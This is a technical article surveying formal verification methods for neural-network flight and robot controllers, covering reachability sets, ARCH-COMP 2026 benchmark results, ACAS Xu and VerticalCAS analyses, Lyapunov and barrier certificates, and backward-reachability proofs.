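Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) ran this loop on a grid in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. They divided the state space into cells, used a verifier to list every action the network could choose anywhere in each cell, and worked out which cells the system could enter next. Their first test, with 341,523 cells, was the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Listing the actions took 73 seconds with the solver ReluVal and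 about 16 hours with Reluplex. Trying a hundred random points per cell took longer than ReluVal and missed an action in one cell. Eventually only goal states remained in the reachable set, which proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state. The proof held even when disturbances changed the commanded acceleration by up to a quarter of its maximum.

The car has only two state variables, position and velocity. A grid with a hundred values for each of six variables would have 10¹² cells, so most tools for aircraft track one set of states, or a few, instead of dividing the whole state space into cells.

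### Why the sets grow

If a system's single state variable x becomes x + u at each step and its controller returns u = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x. When x starts between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.5 and 0.5.

A program that passes only intervals between controller and plant computes a wider range. Given x in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], it puts their sum in [−1.5, 1.5]. This range allows for x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the controller gives that command only at x = −1. The error compounds at each step. After ten steps the computed interval is ±1.5¹⁰, or about ±58, so the system appears unstable even though the controller has brought the true state within ±0.001.

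Boxes cause a second kind of growth, called the wrapping effect, when an aircraft turns. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If each new box is rotated and enclosed in the same way, the box is sixteen times as wide after eight turns, even though the real set is back where it began.

### Sets that keep the dependence

A zonotope avoids both problems by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, x = a and u = −0.5a, so x + u = 0.5a, which is exact. Rotation is also exact because it only changes the multiples.

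A network's ReLUs bring some of the slack back. The same controller, written as a network, is u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). A zonotope can't follow the kink in a ReLU, so it uses a sloping band wide enough to cover it and adds a new unknown for the position within the band:

ReLU(x) = 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25b,  ReLU(−x) = −0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25c

Substituting these gives

x + u = 0.5a − 0.125b + 0.125c

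which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This is wider than the true range, but it still shrinks at every step. After ten steps the bound is ±0.056, which is enough to show that the controller works.

Zonotopes are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) argues that convex sets are often too loose because a network turns a simple set of inputs into a complicated set of outputs. Aircraft motion can have the same effect. An aircraft that flies straight for 10 seconds at 1,000 feet per second, with a heading known only to within 30 degrees either way, ends up somewhere on an arc. Any convex set containing that arc also includes points up to 1,340 feet short of it, where the aircraft cannot be. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the unknowns, such as a² or ab,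 so its edges can curve along the arc.

Star sets take a different approach. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, define a star as all the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m

whose coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A linear map moves only the centre c and the vectors v, and cutting the star with a plane only adds an inequality, so both operations are exact. A program can therefore cut a star wherever a ReLU switches and carry on with the two halves. In the example, the cut falls at x = 0. Each half then shrinks by exactly one half per step and never needs cutting again, so two stars give the true answer. In a large network, however, each cut can double the number of stars.

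Taylor models deal mainly with the plant, whose state changes continuously between commands. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. For ẋ = −x over a tenth of a second, with a starting value x₀ between −1 and 1, one such model is

x(t) = x₀(1 − t + t²/2) ± 0.00017

The result still depends explicitly on x₀, so the next step can use that dependence.

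When these sets are still too loose, the usual remedy is to split the starting set, as branch and bound does, and run the loop on each piece. This helps with the plant as well as the network, because the equations of motion are closer to linear within a smaller piece. The pieces can run in parallel, but their number grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Cutting each of six variables into ten slices makes a million pieces.

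A program can also encode the network and the plant over several steps as a single problem, instead of passing sets from step to step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call tools that do this "combinatorial" and those that run the loop described above "propagative". The combinatorial approach keeps the link between early and late states, but the usual encoding, a mixed-integer linear program, doesn't scale to large networks. Their solver, CLIPPER, instead puts linear bounds on the equations of motion into the same graph as the network and applies branch and bound to both. *Closing the Loop* reports significant improvements over earlier solvers. The model moves in discrete steps, so a proof covers the state at each step but not between steps.

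### ARCH-COMP 2026

Closed-loop tools have had their own yearly competition since 2019, as part of the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax uses intervals and polytopes and, unlike the others, assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of once per control period.

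The table shows results for the flight benchmarks and for a ground-robot task used to compare two training methods. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, mid-range pilot acceleration | 2 proved, 2 violated | 2 proved, 2 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |
| VerticalCAS, worst pilot acceleration | 1 proved, 3 violated | 1 proved, 3 violated | – | – |
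| Airplane | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | – | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Undecided |
| Attitude control | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Unclear | Proved, 7.2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | – | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |

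The outcomes for the four tools hardly changed from 2025. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas solvers that analyse a network alone handle far larger ones. Part of the difficulty is that the controller runs repeatedly. In a benchmark that balances a pole on a cart, it acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so it runs 500 times. CORA proved the benchmark's property only with the starting range of every variable reduced to 40% of its original width.

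### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a simplified collision avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It comes from the same 2019 study by Julian and Kochenderfer as the mountain car analysis. The system uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes three inputs: the intruder's height relative to the ownship, the ownship's climb rate, and the time τ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It then scores nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strengthened climb or descent. The system issues a new advisory every second.

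The competition report gives the advisory rates in feet per second, as in "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. The design uses feet per minute, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. The printed equations also make τ increase by one each second, although the text says it decreases. Anyone who programs the benchmark from the report alone would get a different system.

In the benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The original requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose. For most advisories the pilot has three choices each second, which gives up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. Because some tools can't handle so many, the competition also allows two simplified versions,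 in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Neither version covers a pilot whose choices vary, since a different climb rate can change the advisory the networks give.

With mid-range acceleration, the tools proved the property for the two slowest descents and found violations for the other two. With the worst acceleration, only the slowest descent passed. Some of these failures have nothing to do with the networks. If the pilot pulls up at a constant acceleration a, the intruder's relative height after two seconds is

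h(2) = h(0) − 2ḣ(0) − 2a

where ḣ(0) is the initial climb rate, which is negative here. The model allows at most a = g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared. From h(0) = −129 and ḣ(0) = −25.5, even that gives −99.5 feet, half a foot inside the forbidden band. At −28.5 feet per second, every starting height fails. No controller could pass these two cases.

The 22.5 feet-per-second case is closer. If the networks order the ownship to stop descending at once, mid-range acceleration keeps the aircraft about 103 feet apart, while the worst allowed acceleration, which differs by only 1.3 feet per second squared, lets them come within 98 feet. Even a violation would not be a near mid-air collision, because τ starts at 25 seconds and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the check ends. Proofs that cover all time exist for VerticalCAS, but they need other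 methods.

### Airplane, quadrotor, attitude and docking

The airplane benchmark has twelve state variables and uses the standard equations for a rigid body, but otherwise bears little resemblance to a real airplane. Its mass, three main moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1. The network directly commands three forces and three turning moments, and the model treats aerodynamic forces as part of those commands, so it does not represent stall or the time a control surface takes to move. The property requires the sideways position and the three attitude angles to stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds.

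The angles may start anywhere from 0 to 1, so some flights begin at the edge of what the property allows. JuliaReach started a flight with all the uncertain values at their maximum, and the sideways position left its allowed range within 0.7 seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach also found violations. Because rounding errors can make an ordinary simulation misleading, CORA and JuliaReach also computed a narrow reachable set around the failing flight. The controller definitely fails on this model, but the result has almost no bearing on how a real aeroplane would fly.

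The quadrotor model is more physical, with a mass of 1.4 and normal gravity. A network with three hidden layers of 64 nodes sets the controls every tenth of a second, and the vehicle must settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Its position and velocity start within 0.4 of zero along every axis, while its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the vehicle meets the height requirement. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, but it can use graphics processors and the report lists none for the shared machine. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six starting ranges were a hundred times narrower, which reduces the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume.

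In the attitude-control benchmark, a neural network applies torques to turn a rigid body, which must avoid a particular combination of angles and rotation rates for three seconds. Three tools proved that it does. For a fourth, immrax, the results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text says that immrax verified the property. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already attributed differences on this benchmark and on a pendulum benchmark to immrax's assumption of continuous feedback. The other three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time when the network issues commands every 0.05 seconds, but in a simulated run with the same network and continuous feedback, it arrives too late. A proof about the controller therefore depends on the timing of the network's commands.

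In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance,  n = 0.001027

This benchmark remains unsolved. CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but its reachable set exploded over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably also contributes. In its fastest and nearest corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation exceeds the limit. JuliaReach proved the property after the initial velocity range was halved.

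### Training a controller for verification

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for a simple wheeled robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. Both have two hidden layers of 64 nodes. The developers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. For the other, they replaced each state with a small set of states around it and adjusted the weights using the network's outputs over the whole set. A network trained this way should respond less sharply to small input changes, so the sets in the reachability loop should grow more slowly.

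CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could prove only the robust controller safe. Similarly, CORA had succeeded only with the adversarially trained version of the glider's network.

Being easier to analyse doesn't make a controller safe. In the competition's double-pendulum benchmark, the network labelled "more robust" violated its requirement, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the "less robust" network met its own requirement. The "more robust" network had tighter limits, so the result doesn't show that robust training did harm. The report also doesn't compare how well the two navigation controllers steer, and a gentler controller may be slower to react.

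### ACAS Xu in closed loop

ACAS Xu is harder for these methods because the network it uses depends on the previous advisory. If a set of states allows two advisories, the program has to follow both, with a different network for each. In an example from the closed-loop ACAS Xu study by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, a program that combines every possible advisory with every possible set would have 781,250 sets after ten steps. Recording which advisory produced which set reduces this to 512.

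The analysis covered ten encounters in which both aircraft fly at the same height, so only five of the 45 networks were needed. Speeds were constant, the intruder flew straight, and the networks gave a new advisory every two seconds instead of once per second. In nine encounters the aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, since aviation rules normally separate opposing traffic by height. The tenth was head-on. The ownship's starting position could vary by ±5,000 feet in one direction and ±200 feet in the other. NNV and nnenum, two tools based on star sets, each found that the aircraft stayed safely apart in all ten encounters.

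In an earlier version of this work, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues had to leave the second direction out of the NNV analysis because, when both directions were uncertain, the sets kept splitting until the computer ran out of memory. They also moved each encounter forward to shortly before the first turn. According to the later paper, an interval analysis by Clavière and others could verify only 75% of the region when the intruder came from the side.

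nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter on average and NNV about 39 hours, a factor of roughly 800. (The paper's conclusion puts it at four orders of magnitude, which its own figures don't support.) Part of the speed comes from how nnenum treats the plant. It simulates the motion numerically within each set and fits a linear approximation to the result, whereas NNV bounds the nonlinear equations. nnenum's answer therefore counts as a proof only if the approximation error is too small to matter.

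The two tools also produced different aircraft trajectories in two of the encounters. In 1,000 random simulations of the case where the intruder catches up from behind, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by up to about 1,100 feet. The suspected causes are different numerical solvers or slightly different versions of the plant. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can determine whether the advisory is a left or a right turn. Both versions were safe here, but a proof about one doesn't automatically apply to the other, let alone to the software on board.

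Ten encounters are a small part of the problem. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed eight increasingly difficult benchmarks. The last varies the intruder's starting position and heading and both aircraft's speeds over their full ranges, and Sheikhi and Bak considered it beyond existing tools. Even a perfect tool could not prove the system safe on this benchmark for aircraft at the same height, because their random simulations included collisions. The table labels the collision rate of 0.0008 both as a percentage and as collisions per million runs. Only the percentage makes sense for a test of one million runs, and it corresponds to eight collisions. Bak and Tran also found collisions by working backwards from the unsafe states.

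These simulations had perfect sensors and no delay. Sheikhi and Bak suggest adding position errors of 100 feet, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and turns that are slightly too fast or too slow. Each change enlarges the reachable set at every step, so a property provable under ideal conditions may stop being provable well before it becomes false.

### An adaptive controller in 2010

All the controllers discussed so far have fixed weights. NASA also flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that kept learning in flight, designed to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) gave a proof about a controller of this type years before the tools described above. "Bounded" refers to the form of the proof, not to a time limit.

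In this design, a reference model calculates how the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates should respond to the pilot. A conventional controller reduces the error e between the desired and actual rates, and the network adds a correction for the damage. For each of the three rates,

ė = −K_p e − K_i s + w,  ṡ = e

where K_p and K_i are fixed gains, s is the accumulated error, and w is the difference between the network's correction and the true effect of the damage.

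Instead of computing reachable sets, Tiwari looked for a function V that is never negative and falls at no less than a fixed rate whenever the error is too large. V can't fall forever, so the error must keep coming back within its limit. Searching all possible functions is hopeless, so he considered only those of the form V = e² + bs². Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −2K_p e² + 2(b − K_i)es + 2ew

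Setting b = K_i removes the middle term. If w stays between −1 and 1 and the error exceeds 1, the first term outweighs the last, because K_p is at least 2.8 on every axis. The error therefore always returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage and whatever the network's initial weights. (The paper prints b = 10, which matches none of its three integral gains, 12.25, 6.25 and 4, but the argument works on each axis with b equal to that axis's gain.)

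The condition on w is the weak point because it assumes that the network has already learned the effect of the damage to within a fixed error, which is the main thing to verify. A second result doesn't need this condition, but it shows only that the long-run flight error is bounded in proportion to the network's error. A third shows that the weights stay bounded, provided that the damage and the network's internal functions of the aircraft's state don't change. Tiwari considers the first of these two assumptions reasonable and the second strong.

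A related design learns a model of the damaged aircraft by recursive least squares, which updates its estimate with each new measurement. The proof that the estimate converges requires the measurements to vary enough. In an artificial worst case with only 0.1% random variation, the estimate was still 10% wrong after 10,000 updates. The flight controller's model operated close to that worst case, and multiplying the measurements by a large constant before the update made it learn faster.

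## Proving safety and stability without a time limit

A reachability proof that covers ten seconds does not rule out a failure after that. Tiwari's proof about the adaptive F-15 controller had no time limit because it relied on a function V that decreases whenever the error is too large. Researchers now prove properties of neural-network controllers without a time limit in three ways. They train a function like Tiwari's, work backwards from a collision until no route to it remains, or show that the network's outputs always satisfy a rule already proved safe.

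### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function is the standard tool for proving that a system settles. It gives each state a number, roughly a measure of how far the system is from rest, and the proof consists of showing that this number always falls. Let x* be the state where the system should settle, and let g(x) be the state one control period after x, with both the network and the plant included. Li and colleagues give two conditions:

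1. V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x.
2. V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

The one-variable controller in the last section halves the state at each step, so g(x) = 0.5x. The function V(x) = x² is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere, and V(0.5x) = 0.25x², which is less than x² unless x is zero. Each step reduces V to a quarter of its value, so x approaches zero. This proof covers every starting state and any number of steps, whereas reachable sets needed ten rounds of computation to bound the state after ten steps.

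A barrier certificate proves something weaker, that the system never enters an unsafe region. It is a function B with three properties:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is zero or negative and can never cross to where B is positive. Suppose the same loop starts between −1 and 1, and any state at or beyond ±2 is unsafe. Then B(x) = x² − 1 works because it is at most 0 at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe region, and whenever x² ≤ 1, the next value of B is at most 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. A barrier certificate suits collision avoidance better than a Lyapunov function because two passing aircraft have no resting state to return to.

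For a real aircraft, the Lyapunov conditions usually hold only inside a limited box of states. V can fall while the state drifts out of the box, where the proof no longer applies, so the guarantee covers only starting states in a set {V ≤ c} that fits inside the box. A state that moves continuously can't leave this set, because V would have to rise above c. In a discrete-time model, the verifier also has to check that no step jumps out of the box.

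### Training a certificate and attacking it

Tiwari found his function by hand because the error equations were simple. For a neural-network controller, researchers usually train V as a second network, in a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Sample some states and train V on them, with a loss function that penalises violations of the conditions.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates them.
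3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, V is a valid certificate.

Suppose a controller overcorrects, so that g(x) = −0.5x, and the candidate is V(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(−x). At x = 1, V is 1. The next state is −0.5, where V is 1.5, so x = 1 is a counterexample. Further training might reduce the 3 to 1.5. V then falls from x to 0.75x when x is positive, and from 1.5|x| to 0.5|x| when x is negative, so the condition holds everywhere. The controller was already stable when the first candidate failed, so failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a controller is unstable.

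For the second step, Li and colleagues combine the controller, the plant and V into a single expression, V(x) − V(g(x)), and let α,β-CROWN bound it. At the resting state this expression is exactly zero, so no verifier can prove it positive over a region that contains that state. Their example code allows a small tolerance instead. It requires

V(g(x)) < 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶

over a square that extends 2 units either way in each of two state variables. As long as the state stays in the square, repeating this inequality brings V down to about 10⁻⁵ and no further. What the verifier proves is that the system ends up very close to the resting state, which is normally good enough for an aircraft.

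### Checking a certificate region by region

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) certifies ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions V for continuous-time plants, ẋ = f(x). V must fall at every moment, so its slope multiplied by the velocity, ∇V · f(x), must be negative. This is easier to check for a ReLU network because the network is linear wherever the same ReLUs are on. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left. For the plant ẋ = −x, V therefore changes at the rate −x on the right and x on the left, both of which are negative.

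Hyperlyve does this for thousands of regions, starting in one and crossing each face into the next until it has listed them all. A linear function over a flat-sided region is smallest at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners is enough to show that it is positive. V's slope is constant within a region, so only the plant's equations need to be bounded, which Hyperlyve does with branch and bound. The regions don't depend on one another, so many processor cores can share the work. Hyperlyve leaves out only a box of radius 10⁻⁶ around the resting state, while rival tools leave out radii from about 10⁻⁴ to 0.1.

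The paper's most demanding controlled system is a two-joint robot arm with four state variables, whose controller is a network with four layers of 64 neurons. Training and proving a certificate took 53 minutes on average. Hyperlyve checked the finished certificate in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which treated the whole box as one problem, had not finished after an hour. Counterexamples become harder to find as training progresses. All three tools found one within three seconds for an early candidate with many violations. For a late candidate that failed in a single region, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck ran out of time.

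The states from which the arm certainly settles form a smaller set inside the box specified for Hyperlyve, as they do for any Lyapunov function. Every angle in the box lies within 22.5 degrees of rest, but an arm at the edge of that range with a joint still moving outwards leaves the box immediately, however V changes. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore overstate Hyperlyve's advantage when they say that it certifies the whole box they specify, whereas some rivals certify only the states from which the system provably settles.

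Four state variables are also few for an aircraft; the quadrotor in the ARCH competition has twelve. The paper's largest certified system has ten, but it models an epidemic and has no controller. Hyperlyve listed all 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in eight seconds, but that computation did not include aircraft motion.

### Working backwards from a collision

Backward reachability starts with the unsafe states and computes every state from which the system could reach them. If none of these is a permitted starting state, the system is safe for all time. The search skips the great majority of encounters, which end harmlessly.

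Bak and Tran applied it to ACAS Xu, using the idealised model from the opening section, with perfect sensors, instant compliance and a straight-flying intruder. They also changed the controller slightly by adding quantization, which rounds positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network runs. Every state in a grid cell then produces the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find the advisory for the whole cell. The method works for a network of any size or type because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

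The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the collision states into cells. By symmetry, the intruder can always be at the origin flying east, with the ownship somewhere within 500 feet. Each cell also records the last advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same height or closing vertically.
2. Move each cell back one second, assuming that the ownship was following that last advisory.
3. Run the networks on the earlier states, and keep only those for which a network really gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
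4. Repeat from step 2 with the states that remain. If none remain, no route leads into that cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has reached a permitted start, and the rounded system is unsafe.

In one cell, for example, the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second and the last advisory was "strong left". One second earlier, the ownship was about 1,000 feet further back and heading 3 degrees more to the right. The program runs five networks for that earlier state, one for each possible previous advisory. If none of them returns "strong left", the collision can't have happened this way.

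The step back introduces no over-approximation of its own. The turn rate is constant between advisories, so the positions and velocities one second earlier are linear functions of the present ones. Sets much like the star sets of the last section can therefore represent them exactly. When the search reports a collision, Bak and Tran take a starting state from it and simulate the original networks without rounding. If the simulation shows no collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and repeat the search. They prove that this process eventually ends with either a safe rounded system or a collision in the original one.

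The table shows their main runs, on a server with 128 virtual processors. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Initial grid: position, speed, heading | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | 500 ft, 100 ft/s, 1.5° | Collisions in the original networks | Usually under a minute |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | 250 ft, 50 ft/s, 1.5° | Rounded system proved safe | 32 minutes |
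| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Refined repeatedly | Collision in the original networks | Not given |
| 200 | 185 | 250 ft, fixed speeds, 1.5° | Rounded system proved safe | 61 seconds |

The first run found collisions without having to check all 1,267,200 cells. In one, the ownship is slow and begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, which is already too late. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. In another, more worrying collision, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into the way. A collision avoidance system can therefore cause some collisions even if it reduces the total number.

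A third collision suggests a flaw in how the networks receive the intruder's bearing. The bearing runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps by 360 degrees when the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft. A few seconds before this collision, the bearing made that jump and the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. If they are right, replacing the bearing with its sine and cosine, which don't jump, might remove the fault.

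Random simulation would have found some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same height and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. In another hundred batches with the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. That collision required the aircraft to start 75 seconds from losing vertical separation, a combination that random sampling rarely produces.

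The safety proof covers only fast aircraft. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof leaves out the speeds at which most unmanned aircraft fly. It also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second and could pass through it between checks. The search covers all starting positions, so it would probably catch a similar encounter with slightly different timing, but this argument is not a proof. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets would extend the analysis to the time between checks.

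The proof also applies only to the rounded system. Installing the rounding step on board would make it apply to the aircraft. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table but need only as much storage as a network. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly and make verification much simpler.

They compare their fixed-speed run with an earlier forward-reachability study of HorizontalCAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu with smaller networks, which took 227 processor-hours at the same speeds. Their backward run took 61 seconds on 128 processors, or about two processor-hours, which is roughly a hundredth of the earlier study's processor time. The earlier method could also allow for sensor error, imprecise turns and slow pilots, and it analysed the network without rounding.

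### Joining forward and backward analysis

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute sets of states forward from the starting states and backward from the unsafe ones. For a ten-step problem, they might compute eight steps forward and two steps back. If no forward set touches the unsafe region, and the last forward set doesn't touch any of the backward sets, the system stays safe for all ten steps. Each computation covers fewer steps, so less over-approximation error builds up.

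Disturbances such as gusts complicate the backward half of the analysis, because one state can then lead to several. To prove that the aircraft avoids a collision, the backward set must contain every state that could lead to a collision, and the proof stays valid if the set includes extra states. To prove that the aircraft reaches a goal, the set must contain only states that lead to the goal under every disturbance, and the proof stays valid if some of those states are left out. FABRIC uses separate algorithms for the two cases.

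In the collision case, an optimiser finds the lowest and highest values that each state variable could have had one step earlier, and these bounds form a box. The program repeats the search inside each new box, where its approximations of the network and plant are tighter, until the box stops shrinking. For an aircraft attitude model with six state variables, this method took less time than an older tool and produced sets with less than 1/2,900 of the volume.

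FABRIC's combined analysis was up to seven times as fast as forward analysis alone on a simplified car model. On the attitude model, it cut the time needed to prove that the aircraft avoids the unsafe states from 97–120 minutes to 58–70, but it took longer than forward analysis to prove that the aircraft reaches its goal. Three tools in the ARCH competition settled an attitude problem in under eight seconds, but with a different controller and requirement, so FABRIC's gains are clearest in comparison with the forward method it extends.

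FABRIC's proofs cover only a fixed number of steps, between 10 and 50 in these tests. Bak and Tran's result holds for all time because their search continues until no earlier states remain. FABRIC's backward algorithms might make an open-ended search possible for aircraft whose motion is too complicated for Bak and Tran's exact step.

### Reusing a proof about an abstract controller

Control engineers have often already worked out which commands are safe in each state, without reference to neural networks. They write this down as a control envelope, a rule that allows any of the safe commands in a given state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* presents VerSAILLE, a method for transferring proofs about such envelopes to neural networks.

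In a one-variable example, the plant is x′ = x + u, where x′ is the next state, and x must stay between −1 and 1. The envelope permits any command u that keeps x + u in that range, so any controller that obeys it keeps x within the limits forever. The network from the last section, u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), obeys the envelope for every x between −1 and 1 because x + u = 0.5x. Checking a single step for every x in the range therefore proves safety for all time, without computing reachable sets.

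For an aircraft, the proof about the envelope is the hard part. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that combine commands with differential equations, and the proof assistant KeYmaera X checks proofs written in it. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true after every permitted command. VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a formula and generates one open-loop property, which requires the network's command to satisfy the formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that this property, unlike most open-loop properties, makes the closed loop safe.

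Ordinary network verifiers can't check the formula, however, because they generally handle only linear conditions in a simple arrangement. A falling or accelerating aircraft follows a curve, so the formula contains squares and products, joined by many layers of "and" and "or". Mosaic, the second half of the method, divides the problem into pieces the verifiers can handle. It replaces each curved condition with straight-line bounds, splits the inputs into regions and gives each region to the verifier nnenum. Some of the resulting counterexamples exist only because the bounds are inexact, so Mosaic checks each one with an exact solver. This is feasible because the network is linear near a counterexample. For VerticalCAS, rewriting the formula naively could have produced 39 trillion separate questions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

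Earlier work on the ACAS X family had already produced a proved envelope for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of its nine networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". The intruder flew level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, with 6 to 40 seconds left before loss of horizontal separation. The ownship could climb or descend at up to 100 feet per second.

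| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
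| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network's instruction to the pilot changes from climb to descend, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The last column gives the number of regions but not their size, so 49,428 regions don't necessarily cover more encounters than 5,259. The lists are complete, so an engineer could use them to retrain the network or to switch to another controller in exactly those states. Some of the regions may never matter in flight, because the check covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the aircraft would never reach under the networks' control.

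"Safe" also has a restricted meaning in this table. The analysis ignores the advisory "clear of conflict", so it can't detect a network that fails to warn the pilot when it should. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well. The two proofs also don't show that the whole system is safe, because the system switches between networks. If the "do not climb" network correctly orders a climb, the next advisory comes from one of the six networks that failed.

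The same paper describes a network trained to steer a Zeppelin in gusty wind. The network performed very well in simulation, yet the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the state space. The failures required unlikely sequences of gusts, which the random simulations had not produced.

### What each method needs and how it scales

| | Trained certificate | Backward search | Reused proof |
|---|---|---|---|
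| What someone has to supply | A function V or B that passes the check | A grid on which to round the state | A proved envelope and its invariant |
| What the proof covers | The network itself | The network with rounded inputs | The network itself |
| Largest controlled case above | Robot arm: 4 state variables, 256 neurons | ACAS Xu: 5 rounded quantities, 45 networks | VerticalCAS: 3 inputs, 270 ReLUs per network |
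| What makes it expensive | State variables and regions of V | Number of grid cells | ReLUs and the complexity of the envelope |

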